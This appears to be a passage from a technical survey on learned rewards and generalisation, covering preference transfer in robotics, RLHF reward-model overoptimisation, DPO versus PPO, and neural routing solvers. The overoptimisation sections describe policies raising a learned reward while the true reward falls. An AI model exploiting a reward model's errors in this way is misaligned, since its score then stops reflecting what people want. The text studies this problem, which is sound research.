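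Yang and colleagues found a similar loss with forward-backward representations, which turn a reward into a task vector for an already trained policy. They computed the vector once from the true reward and once from a reward model fitted to comparisons. The fitted rewards clustered around the middle of the range, and the policy's returns on two walking-robot tasks were much lower than with the true reward. The policy network was the same both times, so the error in the learned reward caused the loss. The researchers attribute such errors mainly to having few labels.

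### Carrying preferences to a new task

People may prefer direct, smooth movements whether a robot is closing a drawer or opening a door. If people's judgements overlap across tasks, a reward model for a new task could start from comparisons collected on old ones. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with robots.

The method starts with people's comparisons of movements from a few source tasks. One network converts each movement into a vector, and the difference between two vectors represents a comparison. A second network compresses these differences and is trained to make them similar across tasks while preserving which movement people preferred. The method also fits a reward model to all the source comparisons.

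On a new task, the policy produces movements that no person has labeled. The program uses a technique called optimal transport to match new pairs of movements to old pairs whose compressed differences relate similarly to the others in their own set. Each new pair receives the label with the most weight among its matches. The reward model trains on these borrowed labels while the policy trains on the rewards that model predicts.

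Borrowed labels can be wrong, so each has a weight

$$w = \max_k p_k \cdot e^{-D/\bar D},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the matches with label $k$, $D$ is the error when the second network reconstructs the new pair from its compressed form, and $\bar D$ is the average error for source pairs. Suppose 70% of a pair's matches favour the same movement. If the pair is as easy to reconstruct as an average source pair, its weight is $0.7e^{-1} \approx 0.26$. If its error is three times as large, the weight falls to 0.03. Pairs unlike anything in the source tasks therefore have little influence.

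The researchers call the method "zero-shot", but the term applies only to the human labelling. The policy still trains on the new task.

The experiments covered eight target tasks in simulation, with 100 human comparisons for each source task and usually two or three source tasks per target. Across five training runs per task, PrefO2O matched or beat a policy trained on the target task's true reward with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It also matched or beat preference training with labels computed from that reward. When the source and target tasks used different robots, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points.

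Wang and colleagues attribute part of the success to starting with pretrained networks. This could explain a lead over preference training without them, but it explains less of the lead over SAC, which receives the true reward from the first step and has no reward model to learn. Another reason may be that the learned reward is better shaped than the true reward, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

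On a physical robot arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and picked up an object and placed it in a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches movements without first learning a shared representation, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at placing the object. Ten attempts per task give only a rough estimate, and the physical tests did not include a policy trained on the true reward.

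These results support the idea that a description of what people want can be easier to reuse than a policy. They don't show that comparisons transfer better than numerical rewards, because none of the tested methods learned from such rewards on the source tasks and then moved to the target. The method also assumes that the tasks are related. Wang and colleagues say that transferring preferences that depend on a kind of behaviour absent from every source task remains an open problem.

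### Overoptimisation in language models

The most familiar use of learned rewards is in language models, where the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training usually penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence.

The best-known early measurements of overoptimisation are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large reward model in place of people. Its scores served as the reference reward, and it labelled 100,000 comparisons without noise. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

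At first both the learned and the reference reward rose. Beyond a certain point the learned reward kept rising while the reference reward fell, which the researchers call overoptimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the reference reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning and

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

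for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the reference reward is 0.8. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 answers, the reference reward falls to 0.6, no better than choosing the best of six.

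Best-of-$n$ sampling shows the same rise and fall, although it doesn't train the policy and the labels were free of noise. Selecting strongly on an imperfect reward model is therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, even without reinforcement learning or labelling mistakes.

However, purely random errors in the reward model would not produce the fall. Suppose the reference reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, and the learned reward is their sum. An answer with a learned reward of 2 then has an expected reference reward of 1, and an answer with a learned reward of 4 has an expected reference reward of 2. The expected reference reward rises half as fast as the learned reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the actual errors must have had a different distribution or a systematic component.

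More comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the reference reward. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimise more. In this set-up, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the reference reward at a given distance.

### How much a set of comparisons can support

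Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their rule, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence.

Their model treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. For any method of learning from the comparisons, the average gain over the starting policy is then at most

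$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $M$ arises because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws exceeds their mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which grows very slowly with $N$.

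If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. Under the theory, the KL budget should also grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. A policy that exceeds this budget risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a reference reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each learned model, they found the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ sampling earned the highest reference reward on 128 new prompts. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this best $n$. This was too close to the 99.0% explained by $\log M$ to tell the two apart, but $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. The predicted pattern held when simulated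 noise made a third of the labels wrong, though the fit was slightly looser.

The researchers selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy instead of training new policies, and they used labels from a model instead of people. They leave both training new policies and using human labels to future work. The assumption that rewards are independent is also strong, because a real reward model can learn to give similar answers similar scores.

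The theoretical limit comes from the number of answers people examine, not from the use of comparisons. It would be the same if people gave each of those answers an exact score, because the scores would contain no information about the answers they didn't examine. More comparisons help partly because they cover more answers.

Unlike a learned reward, a reward that a program can check, such as whether code passes a complete set of tests, stays correct however far the policy moves from its starting point. The policy can still specialise in its training prompts, just as a routing solver specialises in its training problems even when a program measures every tour exactly.

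### Training directly on a fixed set of comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy can overfit in the same way a reward model does. The policy's probabilities imply a reward, and that reward can be wrong for answers unlike those in the data.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies PPO cannot reach minimise it too. The paper's example has three possible answers and a single comparison, in which A beats B. The table gives the probability of each answer.

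| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives A and B the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, where $\beta$ is now the constant that scales DPO's implied reward. The loss depends only on the ratio $b/a$, so it does not prevent probability from moving to C, which appears in no comparison. PPO cannot choose C here because the KL penalty would be infinite.

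The same problem arises without the zeros, though less severely, because the loss depends on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.001 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.009, although C has a probability of about 0.90 under the first and 0.09 under the second. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers it had not seen, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

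Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks from dialogue to programming, and PPO did better throughout. DPO improved when they reduced the difference between the answers in the comparisons and the model's own. This shift in the answers can occur even when the prompts stay the same, so the results don't show which method does better on unfamiliar prompts.

They also don't count against comparisons in general. PPO learned from preferences too, through its reward model, but it could generate new answers and have them scored, while DPO had only the fixed set. In the three-answer example, a method that kept sampling from the policy would soon draw C, and someone could compare it with A. Xu, Ma and colleagues used DPO's loss with fresh tours in routing, and this method matched PPO. The weakness in the example comes from combining the loss with fixed data.

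A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons has a related weakness, because it then has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) traces the main problem in standard RLHF to this mismatch. The PPO policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments overoptimised for this reason, even though they generated new answers throughout training.

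Answer quality rises and then falls in direct training, as it does in training with a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by the share of answers that GPT-4 judged better than a human-written one, instead of by a reference reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these shares well, with half the error of a quadratic formula in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. Smaller models were more likely to extend simple patterns in the comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers.

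### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Testing a language model on new prompts is closer to the tests with new cities and game levels. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of using a 7-billion-parameter language model: supervised fine-tuning alone, best-of-16 sampling with a reward model, and RLHF with PPO. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

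The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and also tested on news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. Performance dropped by about the same amount on news articles for all three, so neither the reward model nor PPO improved transfer beyond raising performance in general. PO showed the same pattern on most new routing layouts.

The reward model transferred well to news articles. It predicted 71.6% of human choices there, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts, and people also agreed less with each other about the news articles. A learned reward therefore doesn't always fail on new inputs. But this test used existing summaries, not the output of a policy trained to maximise the model's score.

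The second task was to follow instructions. On a moderately different set of instructions, the three methods' scores against the reference answers again fell by similar amounts. In direct comparisons, RLHF and best-of-16 each gained about 3.5 percentage points against supervised fine-tuning. On instructions with several steps that build on each other, RLHF's score fell much less than the other two. Best-of-16 also used a reward model, so RLHF's advantage on these instructions probably came from training the policy, not just from the preferences.

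In the summarisation task, RLHF also made the answers to a given prompt much more alike. Increasing the KL penalty, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model, reduced both diversity and performance.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also depends on its training examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that supervised training generalises to new problems if its examples cover the methods needed to solve them. Kirk and colleagues did not train a version on a reliable numerical reward, so their results can show what RLHF adds to supervised training but not whether preferences transfer better than rewards.

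## What wider training data, normalisation and adaptation achieve

Most attempts to make routing solvers less specialised keep the reward and the REINFORCE loss. They change the training maps or the network, or they continue training once the test problems are available. Their results help to show how large PO's improvement is.

### Training on many sizes and layouts

Adding training levels reduced memorisation in games, but a routing solver already has unlimited training maps, so it needs new kinds of map instead. Zhou and colleagues combined 31 sizes, from 50 to 200 cities, with 11 layouts to make 341 training tasks. One layout was uniform, and in the other ten the cities were scattered around one or more centres.

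They first retrained ordinary POMO on this mixture. The table compares its average TSP gaps, in percent, with those of two released models trained only on 100-city maps. One is POMO, trained on uniform maps. The other is AMDKD, which trains a separate "teacher" solver on each of three layouts (uniform, clustered and mixed) and then trains one smaller solver to imitate the teachers. The last column shows the gaps for Zhou and colleagues' full method.

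| Test maps | Released POMO | Released AMDKD | POMO, 341 tasks | Full method, 341 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cities, clustered | 6.67 | 2.97 | 2.56 | 2.71 |
| 200 cities, rotation | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| 200 cities, explosion | 2.35 | 2.61 | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| 300 cities, uniform | 6.70 | 7.83 | 4.51 | 3.42 |
| 300 cities, tightly clustered | 16.04 | 11.00 | 3.46 | 2.75 |

On clustered maps with 200 cities, the wider training removed 62% of POMO's gap, although it used 32 million maps and the original POMO recipe uses up to 200 million. The full method brought no further improvement on these maps.

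The mixture includes maps with 200 cities, so this improvement could come from either the new sizes or the new layouts. AMDKD never trained on more than 100 cities, but its gap on the clustered maps was nearly as small, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the new layouts. The explosion maps and the rotation maps, in which some of the cities are rotated about a corner of the square, resemble none of the training layouts. On these maps, the wider training removed only about 20% of the gap and AMDKD gave no consistent benefit, so most of that reduction probably came from the larger sizes.

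The CVRP results support the opposite conclusion. On clustered problems with 200 customers, the gap was 5.6% for the released POMO, 7.6% for AMDKD and 3.1% for POMO trained on the 341 tasks. Vehicle capacity in these problems is $30 + n/5$ for $n$ customers, or 50 for 100 customers and 70 for 200. Training on many sizes therefore also means training on different capacities.

The choice of training maps still limits what a solver learns. When Zhou and colleagues used a less varied set of layouts, none of the methods generalised well. Their full method also had gaps of up to 4.2% on tiny CVRPs with about 20 customers, which are smaller than any in training.

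### Training for quick adaptation

The full method uses meta-learning, which looks for network parameters that a little further training can adapt to a new task. Each round has four steps:

1. A scheduler picks a task. The size rises steadily from 50 to 200 over most of the training, and the scheduler favours layouts on which the solver currently has a large gap compared with LKH3.
2. The program copies the main network's parameters $\theta_0$ and updates the copy once with REINFORCE, usually on 64 maps from the task. This gives adapted parameters $\theta'$.
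3. The adapted copy solves a fresh batch of maps from the same task.
4. The program changes $\theta_0$ in the direction that would have improved the adapted copy's results.

For a plain gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a loss $L$, the adapted parameters are $\theta' = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla L(\theta_0)$. If $L'$ is the loss on the fresh maps, the gradient for the last step is

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L'(\theta') = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla L'(\theta'),$$

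where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta_0$. Computing the term with $H$ is expensive. Leaving it out from the start made training unstable, so Zhou and colleagues included it for the first 50,000 of 250,000 rounds and then dropped it. This halved the training time for the TSP, from five days to two and a half, with similar results.

A small example shows how meta-learning differs from ordinary training. Suppose a network has one parameter $\theta$ and two tasks, with losses $\tfrac{5}{2}\theta^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. Ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses, which gives $\theta = 0.17$. Meta-learning minimises the sum after one gradient step on each task. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that step halves the distance to the first task's best value but reduces the distance to the second's by only a tenth, so meta-learning starts closer to the second, at $\theta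 = 0.39$. After the step, the total loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 from the ordinary starting point. Before the step, however, it is 0.57, compared with 0.42, so meta-learning is not guaranteed to improve zero-shot performance.

It often did in the experiments. The next table gives zero-shot CVRP gaps, in percent, for POMO trained on the 341 tasks, with the scheduler and the meta-learning steps added separately and together.

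| Test problems | POMO | With scheduler | With meta-learning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 customers, clustered | 3.12 | 2.67 | 3.08 | 2.69 |
| 300 customers, uniform | 5.74 | 4.44 | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| 500 customers, rotation | 9.48 | 7.53 | 7.02 | 6.41 |
| 1,000 customers, explosion | 21.73 | 19.03 | 15.39 | 14.15 |

Near the training sizes, the scheduler accounts for most of the improvement, possibly because it leaves the largest maps until the end of training. Meta-learning matters more as the problems grow. With 1,000 customers, the scheduler and meta-learning together cut the gap by 35%, but on TSP maps of the same size and layout they cut it by only 10%, from 20.97% to 18.80%.

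### Changing the normalisation layers

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) question in *MixRoute* whether a solver needs varied training maps. They still trained POMO's network with REINFORCE, using only uniform maps, but replaced its normalisation layers. These layers rescale the vectors after each encoder block to keep training stable.

POMO uses instance normalisation, which takes each of the 128 features, subtracts its average over the places on the map, divides by its standard deviation over those places, then applies a learned scale and offset. Layer normalisation does the same over the features of a single place. Batch normalisation uses each feature's average and standard deviation over a whole batch of maps, and after training it normally uses averages and standard deviations stored from the training maps.

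If a feature is a customer's demand divided by the vehicle's capacity, demands of 1, 5 and 9 with a capacity of 50 give 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, which instance normalisation turns into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With a capacity of 250, the features are five times smaller, but instance normalisation returns the same three numbers, removing the information that a vehicle can now serve far more customers. Batch normalisation using the stored average and spread from the capacity-50 map would return −1.47, −1.22 and −0.98 for the capacity-250 map, preserving the difference between them. In a real network each feature mixes several inputs, so instance normalisation removes less of this information.

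MixRoute computes all three versions and mixes them. For place $n$ with vector $x_n$, a small gate calculates the weights

$$g(x_n) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W[x_n; c] + b\big),$$

where $c$ is the average vector of the map and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The layer then blends the weighted sum with the original vector, in a proportion that it also learns.

Yi and colleagues built a benchmark of 179 shifts to test this: 54 for the TSP, 64 for the CVRP and 61 for the CVRP with time windows. All use problems with 100 places. The shifts cover nine families of layouts, most with several variants, and changes in demand, capacity and time windows. The table gives some of the average percentage gaps from LKH3. A negative gap means the routes were shorter than those LKH3 found with the limited search used here.

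| Solver | TSP, uniform | TSP, clustered | TSP, average | CVRP, uniform | CVRP, clustered | CVRP, capacity | CVRP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.88 | 3.89 | 1.70 | −0.93 | 3.25 | 8.34 | 2.83 |
| MixRoute | 0.54 | 2.12 | 0.87 | −1.03 | 1.82 | 3.36 | 0.72 |
| AMDKD | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.05 | −0.83 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 1.41 |
| ELG | 0.66 | 2.45 | 1.11 | −0.38 | 3.52 | 4.89 | 1.71 |

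On the CVRP, MixRoute was only 0.10 points better than POMO on uniform maps but 2.29 points better on average across the shifted ones. Better optimisation of the training task could hardly explain why the gain was so much larger on shifted maps, so this is much clearer evidence of improved transfer than any of the results for PO.

The average makes the improvement look more widespread than it is, because POMO failed badly on two of the 64 CVRP shifts. Its gap was 43% when the customers lay on a thin ring and 51% when they lay on two narrow strips, one with three times as many customers as the other. MixRoute's gaps on these shifts were −3.3% and 1.6%. Without them, MixRoute's average advantage falls from 2.3 to about 1.2 points.

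MixRoute also did worse than POMO when the width of the time windows changed, with a gap of about 12.6% compared with 7.7%. On CVRPLIB problems with 15 to 1,000 customers, it reduced the overall gap from 11.80% to 7.94%.

### Which part of MixRoute matters

Yi and colleagues also trained POMO with each kind of normalisation alone. The table gives the average gap over the shifted CVRP problems.

| Normalisation | Average gap (%) |
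|---|---|
| Instance (original POMO) | 3.17 |
| Layer | 1.76 |
| None, with only the learned scale and offset | 1.41 |
| Batch | 1.06 |
| All three, with equal weights | 1.20 |
| All three, with the gate (MixRoute) | 0.88 |

Replacing instance normalisation with batch normalisation gives more than 90% of MixRoute's improvement. Mixing with equal weights did worse than batch normalisation alone, although Yi and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from mixing. The gate seems to add a little, since all four MixRoute training runs had a lower average gap on the six families tested than the single run with batch normalisation, by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

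The POMO model in the first row may have been trained differently from the others. According to the paper, all the versions in this comparison had the same training, but the POMO baseline is also described as the released model, and its figures are identical in both places. Comparisons among the other rows avoid this problem, and they show that even a network without normalisation can transfer fairly well.

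The researchers also measured how far the average vector of the places moved when the layout changed. On the shifts where MixRoute helped most, POMO's average moved by about 0.1 and MixRoute's by 2 to 5. Instance normalisation sets each map's average to a learned constant, so POMO's figure has to be close to zero. The measurement confirms that POMO discards this information, but not that discarding it causes POMO's long routes. Yi and colleagues also call the association descriptive, not causal.

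These results complicate the view that narrow training data cause specialisation. Yi and colleagues trained every version on the same maps with the same loss, yet the versions' gaps on unfamiliar problems differed considerably. Training on uniform maps leaves a solver's behaviour on other maps largely undetermined, and the network's design then influences how badly it does there.

Wider training data still helped most with the changes it covered. AMDKD, trained on clustered maps, had about half MixRoute's gap on clustered TSP maps. A version of LEHD trained on varied capacities had a gap of 1.68% when capacity changed, compared with MixRoute's 3.36%.

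Batch normalisation does not always prevent overfitting either. The original Attention Model used it, yet Askari and colleagues found that the model did much worse than POMO on clustered maps. Zhou and colleagues found that standard batch normalisation could make their meta-learning unstable. MixRoute also depends on a deep encoder, so it may help less in decoder-heavy solvers such as LEHD.

Xiao and colleagues give the network a separate light decoder for each kind of training map while keeping one shared encoder. Unlike AMDKD, this method doesn't require training several teachers, but it still requires varied training maps.

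### Adapting to the test problems

A solver can also continue training after deployment through few-shot adaptation, which means training briefly on a small number of problems from the new distribution. Zhou and colleagues used one round of fine-tuning on 1,000 extra maps for each test distribution, separate from the test maps. Their method's gap fell only from 2.71% to 2.60% on the clustered TSP maps with 200 cities. It fell from 18.80% to 13.38% on explosion maps with 1,000 cities, and from 14.15% to 10.45% on the equivalent CVRP maps.

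There is only weak evidence that meta-learning makes this adaptation more effective, as it is meant to. Meta-POMO, an earlier method with a simpler form of meta-learning, improved by almost the same amount on these TSP maps, from 19.88% to 14.48%. Zhou and colleagues did not report few-shot results for ordinary POMO trained on the same tasks, so it isn't clear how much either form of meta-learning helped.

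Adapting to the TSP maps with 1,000 cities and solving 1,000 of them took 6.5 hours on a GPU, compared with 0.8 hours without adaptation. LKH3 solved the same maps almost perfectly in half an hour on 32 processor cores. Adaptation is needed only once for each distribution, so it makes more sense for a company that solves many similar problems than for a single batch.

Active search goes further and trains on each test problem separately. The original form changes the whole network for every problem, which takes an extremely large amount of computation. Efficient active search keeps the network fixed and trains a small set of extra parameters for each problem. Zhou and colleagues combined efficient active search with their method, using 200 rounds per problem. The table gives average gaps in percent, calculated from their results for individual problems.

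| Test problems | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TSPLIB maps, 100 to 299 cities | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 11 TSPLIB maps, 318 to 724 cities | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| 14 CVRPLIB problems, 100 to 748 customers | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The search removed about four fifths of the gap on the smaller TSP maps but only a sixth on the larger ones, where three of the 11 tours became longer. Its memory use prevented tests on still larger problems.

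Few-shot adaptation and active search are not zero-shot, because the first uses problems from the test distribution and the second trains on the test problem itself. Ba and colleagues therefore switched off fine-tuning and active search when they compared zero-shot solvers.

Both methods need a way to score solutions at the time of use, which is easy in routing. *N(CO)²* (2026), on an orienteering problem with uncertainty, uses the same reinforcement-learning objective for active search as for training. If the dispatcher's aim changed, the program could train towards the new reward by using it in that objective, which a fixed policy cannot do. Adaptation can therefore address a reward shift as well as specialisation, although the experiments here changed only the problems.

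### Comparison with preference training

The table puts some of these results beside those for PO and BOPO. The gaps are for the TSP, in percent.

| Change | Test maps | Gap before | Gap after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO instead of REINFORCE, in POMO | 100 cities, clustered | 2.09 | 1.12 | 46% |
| MixRoute's normalisation, in POMO | 100 cities, clustered | 3.89 | 2.12 | 46% |
| 341 training tasks instead of one, in POMO | 200 cities, clustered | 6.67 | 2.56 | 62% |
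| BOPO instead of REINFORCE, in POMO | TSPLIB, 200 to 499 cities | 14.81 | 10.41 | 30% |
| Zhou and colleagues' full method instead of POMO | TSPLIB, over 200 cities | 13.35 | 7.47 | 44% |
| PO instead of REINFORCE, in ELG | TSPLIB, over 200 cities | 5.90 | 5.84 | 1% |
| Few-shot adaptation, in the full method | 1,000 cities, explosion | 18.80 | 13.38 | 29% |

PO did respectably on clustered maps, removing the same share of the gap as MixRoute without new training maps or a new network. But PO removed a larger share on uniform maps (53%) than on clustered ones, while MixRoute removed a smaller share on uniform maps (39%), so more of MixRoute's improvement seems specific to unfamiliar maps. The test sets and starting points also differ between most rows, so small differences in the shares mean little.

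The fifth and sixth rows come from the same table by Pan and colleagues, which includes Zhou and colleagues' method as a baseline. Across all of CVRPLIB, that method had a gap of 6.52%, compared with 10.37% for POMO, while PO barely improved ELG. These results don't directly compare wider data with preferences, because ELG was already built to generalise. A fair comparison would need results for POMO trained with PO on the same benchmarks.

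A preference loss can train any of these networks on any of these maps, so the methods can be combined. Corrêa and colleagues combined PO with training on 16 routing problems but did not isolate its effect on new ones. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (RWPO) adds fine-tuning at each target size, then further training on the solver's own best samples. With these additions, RWPO beat Compass on orienteering problems with up to 2,000 places, where its zero-shot shortfall had been 19%. The improvement required extra training for each target distribution, so it is evidence that adaptation helps, not that preferences improve zero-shot transfer.
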